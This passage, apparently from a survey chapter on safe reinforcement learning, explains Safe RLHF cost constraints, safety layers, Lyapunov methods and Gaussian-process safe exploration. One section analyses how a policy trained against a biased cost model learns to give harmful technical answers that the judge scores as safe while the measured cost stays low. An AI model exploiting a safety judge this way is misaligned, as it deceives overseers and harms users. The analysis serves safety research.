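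Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, they settled for a limit on the average:

$$\mathbb E[C(x,y)]\le-m,$$

where the designer chooses $m$ to control how often harmful answers occur. The usual weakness of averages applies: nine answers with a cost of $-2$ and one with a cost of 15 average $-0.3$. A Lagrangian method enforces the limit, using a moving average of the cost.

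Safe RLHF started from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and went through three rounds of collecting labels, fitting the reward and cost models, and training the language model. From the second round, researchers also searched for prompts that still provoked harmful answers and added them. On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that annotators marked as harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 89 and 80 per cent of comparisons with the original model.

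The adjustable weight probably accounts for part of the improvement. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal but worsened the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the constrained method, as judged by GPT-4. The design of the cost model also mattered, since harmlessness improved much less when they used the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost. However, the headline figure comes from all three rounds, so it also reflects the new labels and prompts. The experiments covered only single exchanges.

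Safe RLHF has the same sampling problem as CPO, since it estimates the average cost from a limited number of answers. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a safety test on prompts that played no part in training. This fixes the weakness of CPO's line search, which checks a policy on the data that shaped it. If the test uses $n$ prompts and the costs have mean $\bar C$ and standard deviation $s$, the model passes only if

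$$\bar C+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}\le\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the limit and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. With 1,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 5 and 95 per cent confidence, the average must be at least 0.26 below the limit. If the model fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model. Training uses a similar but stricter bound, to make passing more likely.

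Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of their algorithm returning an unsafe model is at most the level the user specifies. In experiments on three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, they report safer and often more helpful models. But they define "unsafe" as having an average score from the cost model that is over the limit. They also drop the two terms that tie this score to safety labels, so training the cost model does not place the boundary between safe and harmful answers at zero. The algorithm's safety test controls the error from using a limited number of prompts, but does not account for errors in the cost model.

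Among other successors, *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same alternating updates of the model and penalty weight to systems that handle images as well as text, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two more variants. SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates each answer.

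### Why more data does not remove bias

Suppose the judge's score for an answer is the true cost plus an error, and the error has a random part and a systematic part $\beta(x,y)$. Over many answers the random part averages out. The systematic part converges to its own average,

$$\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[\beta(x,y)],$$

which may be far from zero. A larger sample only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

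This average also depends on the policy $\pi$, so training can make it worse. Suppose a judge assigns a cost of 1 to harmful answers and $-1$ to safe ones, but scores harmful advice in technical language as safe. If 1 per cent of the original model's answers are misjudged in this way and the rest are safe, the true average cost is $-0.98$ and the measured average is $-1$. An audit of typical answers would barely show the difference. If users find the misjudged answers more helpful, training makes them more common, because they earn more reward without raising the measured cost. Once they make up half of all answers, the true average cost is 0, but the measured average is still $-1$. The penalty weight meanwhile falls towards zero, because the measured cost is below the constraint's limit.

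An optimiser finds such gaps simply because the answers that fall into them score well. Reward models have the same problem. Chittepu and colleagues note that maximising a learned reward directly has tended to make answers worse, which is why RLHF penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. That penalty also limits how far a policy can exploit a biased cost model, but it cannot correct the bias.

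New human labels can correct the cost model's errors, provided they cover the answers that the current policy gives. Dai and colleagues collected such labels in every round. The cost model classified 95.6 per cent of test answers correctly in the first round but only 84.5 per cent in the second, probably because the prompts designed to provoke harm were harder to judge. Human annotators labelled only 2.45 per cent of the final model's answers harmful. The cost model could not have established a figure this low, because it was wrong about 15 per cent of the time. The human labels are also uncertain, since the annotators agreed with one another on safety only about 67 per cent of the time.

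## Correcting single actions with safety layers and Lyapunov constraints

A limit on expected cost does not stop a robot from taking a single disastrous action. Two approaches from 2018 constrain what the agent does in each state. A *safety layer* checks every action before the agent takes it and replaces it if it looks unsafe. *Lyapunov methods* keep the limit on expected cost and use it to derive a separate condition for each state.

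### The nearest safe action

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, designed the safety layer for physical systems such as robots and data-centre cooling. In these systems certain measurable quantities, which they call safety signals, must stay below a limit at every step. Write $\bar c(s)$ for the signal in state $s$, such as a temperature, and $\xi$ for its limit. They assume that an action $a$ changes the signal linearly:

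$$\bar c(s')\approx\bar c(s)+g(s)^\top a.$$

A small neural network takes the current state and computes $g(s)$, the sensitivity of the signal to each component of the action. The researchers fit this network to logs of single steps by least squares before reinforcement learning begins. They don't need to know which policy produced the logs, which is useful when the logs come from human operators.

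During learning, the policy network proposes an action $\mu(s)$, and the layer finds the closest action that the model predicts to be safe:

$$\min_a\ \tfrac12\|a-\mu(s)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\bar c(s)+g(s)^\top a\le\xi.$$

If the proposal already satisfies the constraint, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise the closest safe action lies on the boundary, and the shortest way there runs straight against $g$, so $a=\mu-\lambda g$ for some positive $\lambda$. Substituting this into $\bar c+g^\top a=\xi$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives the whole method:

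$$a^*=\mu-\lambda g,\qquad \lambda=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{\bar c+g^\top\mu-\xi}{g^\top g}\Big).$$

Suppose a server room is at 24 degrees and must not exceed 25. One unit of extra load on the first machine heats the room by 2 degrees, and one unit on the second heats it by 1, so $g=(2,1)$. The policy proposes loads of $(1,\,0.5)$, which would bring the room to 26.5 degrees. The excess is 1.5 and $g^\top g=5$, so $\lambda=0.3$ and the layer substitutes $(0.4,\,0.2)$, which brings the room to 25 degrees.

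The layer ignores reward. If the reward is 3 per unit of load on the first machine and 1 per unit on the second, the corrected action earns 1.4, while loads of $(0.5,\,0)$ would earn 1.5 at the same temperature. The policy has to learn such improvements itself.

### Balls and spaceships

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, the agent sets the velocity of a ball that has to follow a moving target along a line or inside a cube. In the other two, it controls the thrust of a spaceship that has to reach a target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. Touching a wall ends the run. The agent learned with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains a network to output a single action for each state and can reuse old data.

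Dalal and colleagues compared the layer with plain DDPG and with DDPG plus a penalty for coming within a certain distance of a wall. They tried six distances between 0.08 and 0.23, in units where the ball's cube has sides of length 1. At every distance, a significant share of runs still ended at a wall, and the best distance differed from task to task. They trained agents with the safety layer ten times on each task and counted no violations. These agents also learned much faster, and on the spaceship tasks they were the only ones that learned at all. A crash ends the run before the ship can find its target, so an agent that never crashes receives far more reward.

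The count of zero excludes the 1,000 runs of random actions per task from which the layer learned its model, and some of those runs could end by breaking the limit. The researchers suggest that in a real plant, a cautious backup controller would take over at a lower limit. The counts also come from evaluation runs, one after each training run.

The choice of logs mattered more than the model's accuracy. Logs in which the agent repeated one random action for a whole run produced a model that fitted its data better, but a safety layer that protected the agent less well, than logs in which the action changed at every step.

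### Several limits, delays and bad models

The formula allows for only one active constraint. Suppose a ball may move at most 0.1 further right and 0.1 further up, and the policy proposes $(0.5,\,0.4)$. The two multipliers are 0.4 and 0.3. The layer applies only the larger correction, which gives $(0.1,\,0.4)$, so the ball still moves too far up. Dalal and colleagues observed no problems in corners, perhaps because their ball's target always stayed at least 0.2 from the walls.

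A general solver can handle several constraints at once, but it has to run at every step. Newer work tries to keep the simple formula. *PoSafeNet* (2026) applies it to several constraints in sequence, which would solve the example above. In a sharp corner, however, the second correction can partly undo the first. *Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-form Solution for Log-Sum-Exp Approximation* (2025) merges the constraints into one smooth function. For $N$ signals, a function of this kind is

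$$\frac1\kappa\log\sum_{i=1}^N e^{\kappa(\bar c_i-\xi_i)}.$$

It is at least as large as the largest excess, and at most $(\log N)/\kappa$ larger. Keeping it below zero therefore keeps every signal within its limit, but requires a small safety margin.

Delayed effects are harder to repair. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, but a layer that predicts one step of 0.1 seconds ahead would intervene only 2 metres before the wall. The linear model also predicts no change when the action is zero. This is about right for the ball, whose action is its velocity, but a spaceship drifting towards a wall with its engines off would seem as safe as one at rest. Dalal and colleagues compensate by tightening the limits, so that the layer starts to act 0.05 from the wall in a corridor of width 1. They restrict their claims to systems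 where one or a few steps are enough to avoid danger.

The corrected action can also be physically impossible. Its distance from the proposed action is the predicted excess divided by the length of $g$, so the correction is very large when actions have little immediate effect on the signal. It could then require more thrust than an engine can produce.

Finally, the layer's corrections are only as accurate as its estimate of $g$. If the model underestimates both sensitivities in the server room by half, it predicts 25.25 degrees for the original proposal, and the layer corrects the proposal only to $(0.8,\,0.4)$, so the room reaches 26 degrees.

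### Learning behind a safety layer

A safety layer can make it harder for the policy to learn from unsafe proposals. In the server room, the layer changes both $(1,\,0.5)$ and $(2,\,1)$ to $(0.4,\,0.2)$. Both proposals then earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor the one closer to being safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) calls this *action aliasing* and compares its effects in two designs.

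A safety layer can map all proposed actions along a line to the same corrected action. In one design, the layer is treated as part of the environment. The critic then learns that all these proposals have the same value, so the policy gets no signal to move along the line. In the other design, the layer is part of the policy network and training passes gradients through it, but the gradient along the line is zero because the corrected action doesn't change. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that this zero gradient can leave learning stuck indefinitely.

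Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both designs. The updates are also identical for stochastic policies trained with advantage estimates from a state-value critic. The designs differ for deterministic policies, and aliasing did more damage when the layer was part of the policy. An error in the critic may help the other design by giving the flat region a slope.

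The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and corrected actions. Markgraf and colleagues adapt this to layers inside the policy by training a second critic to predict future penalties. With suitable remedies, layers inside the policy matched or beat layers outside it across a range of tasks. The penalty weight needs tuning, as fixed penalties generally do, but a poor choice affects learning and reward while the layer still enforces the constraint.

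### Looking more than one step ahead

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, keep the one-constraint formula but replace the immediate signal with a learned critic $h$, because a four-legged robot may scuff a foot now and fall half a second later. The critic predicts whether the robot will stay upright for the next $H$ steps, with higher values for safer situations. The constraint limits how fast $h$ may decrease from one step to the next, an idea from *control barrier functions*, which engineers use to keep a system inside a safe region.

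With $g$ now the gradient of $h$ with respect to the action, and $g^\top a\ge k$ the linearised constraint, the correction becomes

$$a^*=\mu+\frac{\max(0,\,k-g^\top\mu)}{g^\top g+\sigma^2/\rho}\;g.$$

Here $\sigma$ measures the disagreement among several separately trained critics, and $\rho$ sets how strictly the layer enforces the constraint. If $\sigma^2/\rho$ equals $g^\top g$, the layer makes only half the correction. This avoids large corrections based on unreliable predictions, but it also gives the robot less help in unfamiliar situations. Ju and colleagues partly offset this by giving more weight to the most pessimistic critics.

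They trained a simulated robot on flat ground and then tested it with random errors in its actions, pushes and uneven terrain. It completed more runs than either a robot without a safety layer or one whose layer used a conventional one-step barrier condition. Looking 25 steps ahead, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious, which reduced reward and sometimes success. These results support the criticism that the original layer does not look far enough ahead, but the new critic does not guarantee safety and the tests did not include a real robot.

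### A cost budget for every state

In control theory, a *Lyapunov function* assigns a number to each state of a system so that the number never rises as the system moves. The energy of a pendulum with friction is an example. Because the energy keeps falling, one can conclude, without computing its path, that the pendulum will come to rest.

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to costs. Their function $L(s)\ge0$ gives each state a budget for all future cost. For runs that end eventually, with $L=0$ once they have ended, a policy must satisfy

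$$c(s)+\sum_a\pi(a|s)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,L(s')\le L(s)\quad\text{in every state},\qquad L(s_0)\le d.$$

The cost of the current step plus the average budget of the next state has to fit into the current budget. Applied to the first step, the condition says that $\mathbb E[c_0]+\mathbb E[L(s_1)]\le L(s_0)$. Applied to the second, it says that $\mathbb E[c_1]+\mathbb E[L(s_2)]\le\mathbb E[L(s_1)]$. Adding up all the steps cancels the intermediate budgets and leaves

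$$\mathbb E[c_0+c_1+c_2+\cdots]\le L(s_0)\le d.$$

Checking one state at a time therefore guarantees the limit for the whole run, though the limit still applies only to the expected cost.

### Building the budgets from a safe policy

The difficulty is to find a function $L$ that is strict enough to be safe and loose enough to allow improvement. Chow and colleagues start from a baseline policy $\pi_B$ that already meets the limit, such as one that simply minimises cost. Its own expected future cost is a valid $L$, but it leaves the rest of the budget unused. They therefore add an allowance $\varepsilon$ to the cost of each step:

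$$L(s)=\mathbb E_{\pi_B}\Big[\sum_t\big(c(s_t)+\varepsilon\big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{d-J_C(\pi_B)}{\mathbb E[T]},$$

where $\mathbb E[T]$ is the expected length of a run. If the baseline has an expected cost of 2, the limit is 5 and runs last ten steps, the allowance is 0.3 per step. Let $Q_L(s,a)$ be the value of $L$ when the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows the baseline. The condition on a new policy becomes

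$$\sum_a\big(\pi(a|s)-\pi_B(a|s)\big)\,Q_L(s,a)\le\varepsilon.$$

In each state, the new policy may exceed the baseline's budgeted cost by at most the allowance. Among the policies within this limit, the algorithm picks the one with the highest predicted return and uses it as the next baseline.

The two-state task shows the difference from a Lagrangian method. The agent starts on the left in 80 per cent of runs. Moving right from there earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, and the cost limit is 0.2. The baseline policy never makes this move. Each run has only one step, so the allowance equals the whole unused budget.

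| Update | Allowance | Chance of going from the left | Expected cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.192 | 0.392 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.248 | 0.1984 | 0.3984 |

The policy never breaks the limit as it approaches the best policy, which goes with probability 0.25. This takes several updates because the right-hand state receives the same allowance, although the agent has no use for it there. The Lagrangian method instead switched between always going and never going.

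An uneven allowance can be worse. Chow and colleagues also propose choosing the allowances with the largest sum over all states. This puts the entire unused budget in the state that the baseline visits least, because an allowance there adds the least to the expected cost. In the two-state task that is the right-hand state, so the left-hand state gets nothing and the agent never improves on its baseline.

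With known transitions and exact calculations, Chow and colleagues prove that their policy-iteration algorithm never moves from a feasible policy to an infeasible one and never reduces the return. It may still miss the best policy, as the example illustrates. They prove that the permitted policies include an optimal one if the baseline is close enough to it, but checking this requires knowing roughly how far the baseline is from the optimum.

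The allowance also stays the same whatever happens during a run, so an agent that has been unlucky does not become more careful. *Beyond Hard Constraints* avoids this by making the condition depend on the remaining budget.

### Grid worlds and robots

Chow and colleagues tested their algorithms on a 25-by-25 grid. An agent had to reach a goal quickly while being on obstacles for at most five steps on average. Five per cent of its moves went in a random direction. When the algorithms were given the grid's transition probabilities, policy iteration met the limit and earned a good return at every obstacle density up to 50 per cent. A Lagrangian method was near-optimal on most grids but began to break the limit as obstacles became denser. Older methods that replace the limit with a stricter one stayed safe but hardly improved on the baseline.

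They then trained neural networks without the transition probabilities, using either the agent's position or an image of the map as input. The networks started from a random policy, so the guarantee could not apply at first. Once training had found a safe policy, later policies stayed safe too. The Lagrangian agents often earned less reward and broke the limit more, even after an extensive search for a good penalty weight.

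These algorithms need a short list of possible actions, which a robot's motors do not provide. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, offer two ways round this. Averaging the state conditions over recorded states gives an update of the whole policy that is nearly the same as CPO's. The other way is a safety layer that uses the Lyapunov condition. With discounting, the allowance is $\varepsilon=(1-\gamma)(d-J_C(\pi_B))$, and the layer computes

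$$a^*=\mu-\lambda g_L,\qquad\lambda=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{g_L^\top(\mu-a_B)-\varepsilon}{g_L^\top g_L}\Big),$$

where $a_B$ is the baseline's action and $g_L$ is the gradient of expected future cost with respect to the action. (The paper prints a plus sign before $\lambda$, which would push the action further over the limit.) Suppose the baseline's expected cost is 20, the limit is 50 and $\gamma=0.99$, so the allowance is 0.3. With $g_L=(2,1)$, a baseline action of $(0,0)$ and a proposal of $(1,\,0.5)$, the predicted increase in future cost is 2.5. The layer changes the action to $(0.12,\,0.06)$, which reduces the increase to 0.3. Unlike the layer of Dalal and colleagues, this one can respond to harm many steps away, if the learned cost values are accurate.

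On four simulated tasks, including a running robot with a speed limit, the Lyapunov methods quickly brought the cost below the limit and kept it there, while the Lagrangian method's cost hovered around the limit. Using the new safety layer often led to faster learning and fewer violations than updating the whole policy. The whole-policy update, without a line search, was also used in place of CPO, so the results do not show how the original CPO would have performed.

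Results were worse in a harder test, in which a simulated robot had to use a laser scanner to drive to a goal while keeping the total energy of its collisions below a limit. Every method ended training above the limit. Chow and colleagues attribute this to errors in the networks, randomness in the task and a limit that was too strict. The Lyapunov methods still reached the goal within the limit more often than the others, both in the building they had trained in and in a larger one.

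The researchers then ran one trained policy on a real Fetch robot, which covered 500 metres in an office with narrow corridors and people walking about. The robot avoided obstacles, but it wobbled, which it had not done in simulation, and sometimes stopped when it found no clear path. It made 60 trips, too few to rule out a collision rate of a few per cent. Because all the training took place in simulation, the trial tested safety at deployment.

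### What each method needs and guarantees

| | Safety layer (Dalal and colleagues) | Lyapunov methods (Chow and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | A measurable signal, its limit and logs of varied actions | A policy that already meets the limit |
| Quantity limited | The signal at every step | Expected total cost |
| Conditions for the guarantee | Accurate linear model, at most one active constraint, a safe action within reach | Known transitions and exact values |
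| Phase covered | Training and deployment, but not the collection of logs | Every policy from the safe baseline onwards |

The safety layer suits torque limits because, as Kushwaha and colleagues note, exceeding one even once can cause irreversible damage. The Lyapunov condition suits costs that add up, such as wear. The safety layer must stay on after training, since the policy may still rely on its corrections.

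*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) warns that the set of permitted choices can be empty in such methods. A Lyapunov method can in principle always fall back on its baseline, but if it overestimates the baseline's cost, the allowance can become negative and rule out the baseline too. The method therefore depends critically on the quality of its learned cost values. Fan and Li (2019), in *Safety-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning via Online Gaussian Process Estimation*, also treat a learned cost value as a Lyapunov function, and they estimate its uncertainty.

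A safe starting policy can provide protection even without cost values. *SPoRt* (2025) requires, during training as well, that the new policy never choose an action more than $\alpha$ times as often as a safe base policy does. Over $T$ steps, no run can become more than $\alpha^T$ times as likely as before, so the probability of failure grows by at most that factor. With $\alpha=1.01$ and 500 steps, the factor is about 145. If the base policy fails once in 100,000 runs, the new policy fails at most about once in 700. If the base policy fails once in 100 runs, there is no useful guarantee, because the bound on the failure probability exceeds 1.

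## Exploring safely with a Gaussian-process estimate of safety

A planetary rover can damage itself on a steep slope, but when it lands nobody knows exactly where the steep slopes are. A safety layer would need logs of earlier driving, and a Lyapunov method would need a policy that is already safe. Another approach starts with only a few places known to be safe and assumes that safety changes gradually from one place to the next. The agent measures safety where it is, predicts it for places it has not visited, and goes only to places it is highly confident are safe.

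The *safety function* $f(s)$ is high in safe states and low in dangerous ones, the reverse of a cost. The agent must keep $f(s_t)\ge h$ at every step while learning $f$ from noisy measurements.

### Predicting safety near a measured point

A *Gaussian process* (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. At any finite list of positions, the function's values have a joint normal distribution. The *kernel* $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the values at two positions, and so expresses how similar they are likely to be. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel

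$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\Big),$$

where $\ell$ is the *length scale*. At $\ell=1$, values at positions 0.4 apart have a correlation of 0.92, and values at positions 3 apart have a correlation of only 0.01.

Before any measurement, the GP here has mean 0 and variance 1 everywhere. Suppose the agent then takes readings $y_1,\dots,y_t$ at positions $x_1,\dots,x_t$, each with independent normal noise of variance $\sigma_n^2$. Conditioning the normal distribution on these readings gives a new mean and variance at every position, called the posterior mean and variance:

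$$\mu_t(x)=\mathbf k_t(x)^\top(K_t+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}\mathbf y_t,\qquad \sigma_t^2(x)=k(x,x)-\mathbf k_t(x)^\top(K_t+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}\mathbf k_t(x).$$

The matrix $K_t$ holds the covariances between the measured positions, and the vector $\mathbf k_t(x)$ holds those between $x$ and each measured position. The variance depends on where the agent took its readings but not on their values.

Take a length scale of 1, a noise variance of 0.01, a safety threshold of 0, and a single reading of 1 at position 0. The formulas reduce to

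$$\mu(x)=\frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{1.01},\qquad \sigma^2(x)=1-\frac{e^{-x^2}}{1.01}.$$

Suppose the agent certifies a position as safe if the mean minus two standard deviations is at least 0. The last column of the table shows this lower bound recalculated after a second reading of 1 at position 0.4.

| Position | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Lower bound after second reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
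| 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.48 | −0.08 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.66 | 0.31 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.99 | −0.06 |

After the first reading, the agent may go as far as 0.46. Predicted safety at 0.5 is almost as high as at 0.4, but slightly too uncertain to certify. The agent can go to 0.4 and measure again, which extends the safe set to positions it has not visited. If the second reading is 1, the safe set extends to 0.97. If it is 0.5, the safe set extends only to 0.58, because the agent then expects safety to keep falling.

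### Keeping a way back

A state can be safe to occupy but impossible to leave. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defined safety as the ability to return. Most exploration algorithms at the time assumed that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other, a property called *ergodicity*. This assumption fails for most physical systems, such as a helicopter, which cannot take off again after a crash.

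In their definition, someone may recall the agent at a random moment. An exploration policy is safe at level 0.98 if some return policy would then bring the agent home with probability at least 0.98. A single return policy has to work whatever the surroundings turn out to be. If the agent knows that one of two roads leads home but not which one, it cannot rely on getting back, even though a way back exists.

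Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so they enforce a stricter condition that is easier to compute. Their algorithm replaces the uncertain transition probabilities with their averages and subtracts a penalty for the uncertainty. It then solves an ordinary MDP to find the best return policy from each state, and a CMDP to find the best exploration policy with a sufficient chance of return. A linear program can solve both.

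They tested the algorithm on a simulated 2 by 1 kilometre area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. They measured how much the rover reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of its height map over 15,000 steps.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A moderate safety requirement therefore helped exploration, although relaxing the required probability of return from 0.98 to 0.70 helped much more. A guaranteed return was impossible in this terrain. Moldovan and Abbeel do not prove that their agent will eventually explore everything it safely could.

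### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) gave a guarantee of that kind for a simpler problem. Its algorithm, SafeOpt, looks for the best setting of a device when every setting it tries must perform above a threshold. One of the paper's tests was on spinal cord stimulation, where a bad setting could harm a patient. The problem is simpler because the device can switch directly from any setting to any other, so the algorithm doesn't have to find a safe path between them.

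In each round, SafeOpt uses a GP to certify a set of settings as safe. It narrows these to the settings that might be the best and those that might allow it to certify others, then tries the one with the widest confidence interval. With high probability, it avoids unsafe settings and converges to the best setting it can reach through safe ones. It may not reach a better setting on the far side of an unsafe region.

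### SafeMDP

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) combined SafeOpt's confidence intervals with the requirement that the agent be able to return to safe states. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, works in an MDP with finitely many states, where the agent knows exactly where each action leads and only the safety function is unknown.

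For each state, SafeMDP computes an interval that should contain the true value of $f$:

$$\big[\mu_{t-1}(s)-w_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(s),\;\;\mu_{t-1}(s)+w_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(s)\big].$$

The multiplier $w_t$ sets the degree of caution. SafeMDP intersects this interval with all earlier ones and calls the ends of the overlap $l_t(s)$ and $u_t(s)$. The lower bound can never fall, so the safe set never shrinks. But a state certified by mistake also stays certified, regardless of later readings.

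The algorithm starts from a *safe seed* $\hat S_0$, a set of states that the designer knows to be safe and between which the agent can travel without leaving the set. A single state is enough if the agent can stay there. Each round then has four steps:

1. **Certify nearby states.** SafeMDP assumes that $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance $d$, which makes it *Lipschitz continuous*. It certifies every state $s$ for which some state $s'$ in the current safe set satisfies
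$$l_t(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge h.$$
In the example, the lower bound at position 0 is 0.79, so with $L=2$ this rule certifies positions up to just under 0.4.
2. **Remove traps.** The new safe set $\hat S_t$ contains only the certified states that the agent can reach in one step from the old safe set, and from which it can return there through certified states. The return may take many steps.
3. **Choose where to measure.** A safe state is an *expander* if a favourable reading there could certify something new, which means that $u_t(s)-L\,d(s,s')\ge h$ for some uncertified $s'$. SafeMDP picks the expander with the widest interval.
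4. **Go there and measure.** The agent takes the shortest path through certified states and updates the GP with the new reading.

For example, the second step matters when a flat ledge lies below a drop. The rover may be able to descend to the ledge and stand on it safely, but SafeMDP excludes the ledge if every way off is too steep. The algorithm stops when no expander has an interval wider than a chosen accuracy $\varepsilon$.

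Turchetta and colleagues prove two guarantees that hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the assumptions are correct and $w_t$ is large enough. The first is that the agent never visits an unsafe state. The second is that, after a finite number of readings, the safe set contains every state that any algorithm could certify from the same seed with measurements of accuracy $\varepsilon$. To their knowledge, this is the first full exploration result for MDPs with a safety constraint.

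### A simulated rover on Mars

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a height map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. The rover can move in four directions, and fails if it tries to climb a slope steeper than 30 degrees. The safety function is the height difference between neighbouring squares, so a move can be safe downhill and unsafe uphill. For extra caution, they set the threshold at 25 degrees, which allows a climb of 47 centimetres per square instead of 58.

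The GP modelled the heights with a Matérn kernel, which permits rougher functions than the squared-exponential kernel. The length scale was 14.5 metres, and the measurement noise had a standard deviation of 7.5 centimetres. The rover started on flat ground between a hill it could not climb and a crater that would trap it once inside.

SafeMDP explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds without an unsafe action. The researchers also removed parts of the algorithm to see what each contributed:

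- Without the focus on expanders, the rover stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area in the same number of rounds.
- Without the requirement of a way back, it soon reached a state from which no safe path led to its next target.
- Without the safety condition, it crossed the rim of the crater and then attempted an unsafe action.
- A rover that moved at random also attempted an unsafe action, after some exploration.

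The test shows that the expanders and both safety conditions are useful, but it is weaker evidence for the theorem, because the rover did not use the theorem's intervals. Turchetta and colleagues fixed a much smaller multiplier and certified states directly from the GP's intervals instead of with the Lipschitz rule. They also report having to tune the kernel's settings to make the rover both safe and able to explore well, which a real rover could not do by trial and error.

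### Adding a reward

SafeMDP maps the safe area without considering reward. But a rover also has scientific work to do, and some safe places may not be worth visiting. *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (Wachi, Sui and colleagues, 2018) adds a second GP for the reward. The agent prioritises unvisited states that would significantly improve its estimate of the total reward it can achieve.

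Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the 2018 method guarantees safety but not a nearly optimal reward. In their method, SNO-MDP, the agent first expands the safe set much as SafeMDP does. It then maximises reward within that set, using the upper end of each state's reward interval so that it keeps trying states that might be valuable. With high probability, the resulting policy is close to the best safe one after a bounded number of steps.

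Exploring the whole safe area first can waste much time, so Wachi and Sui add a test for stopping early. The agent assumes the case most favourable to further exploration, in which every uncertified state that might be safe is safe and has the highest plausible reward, while every state certified as safe has the lowest. If the best plan under these assumptions stays inside the certified area, the agent can stop expanding it. A more practical version also accounts for how likely each uncertified state is to be safe, but gives up the guarantee on reward.

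The comparison used a Mars map of 40 by 30 squares with a randomly generated reward. A score of 1 is what an agent achieves if it knows the reward and safety functions from the start.

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP, practical early stopping | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP, early stopping with guarantee | 0.78 |
| Wachi and colleagues' 2018 method | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

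Most of SNO-MDP's advantage comes from early stopping, since without it the method earns less reward than its 2018 predecessor. No method took an unsafe action, so the comparison concerns reward only. The comparison with SafeMDP is uneven because SafeMDP is not designed to maximize reward.

*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) extends the same idea with an algorithm called GoOSE. An ordinary, unsafe algorithm proposes a state to visit. If GoOSE has already certified that state as safe, the agent goes there. Otherwise GoOSE takes safe measurements until it can certify the state or conclude that it cannot, in which case the ordinary algorithm proposes another. The agent therefore learns about safety only where the task requires it. GoOSE also certifies several steps ahead at once. If the measurements already show that every state in a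 chain of 100 is safe, SafeMDP still needs 99 rounds to add them all, whereas GoOSE needs one.

### Known dynamics

SafeMDP, SNO-MDP and GoOSE all assume that the result of each action is known exactly in advance. A rover that slips on sand may end up in the wrong square, and it may be unable to follow a return route that exists on the map.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends SafeMDP and GoOSE to random transitions. In its version for finitely many states, a state is in the safe set only if the agent can reach it and return without leaving the certified area, despite the randomness. The paper also adapts the method to continuous states and to a robot arm that has to push unfamiliar objects without causing damage. The agent must know the probability of each outcome in advance, so the method can handle a rover's slipping only if it happens no more often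 than the designer expected.

### How rough the safety function may be

No finite number of readings can rule out a narrow pit between two of them. The GP methods exclude such pits by assuming a limit on how rough the safety function is, relative to the kernel. Consider a function built from kernel-shaped bumps, $f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i k(x,x_i)$. Its *norm* is

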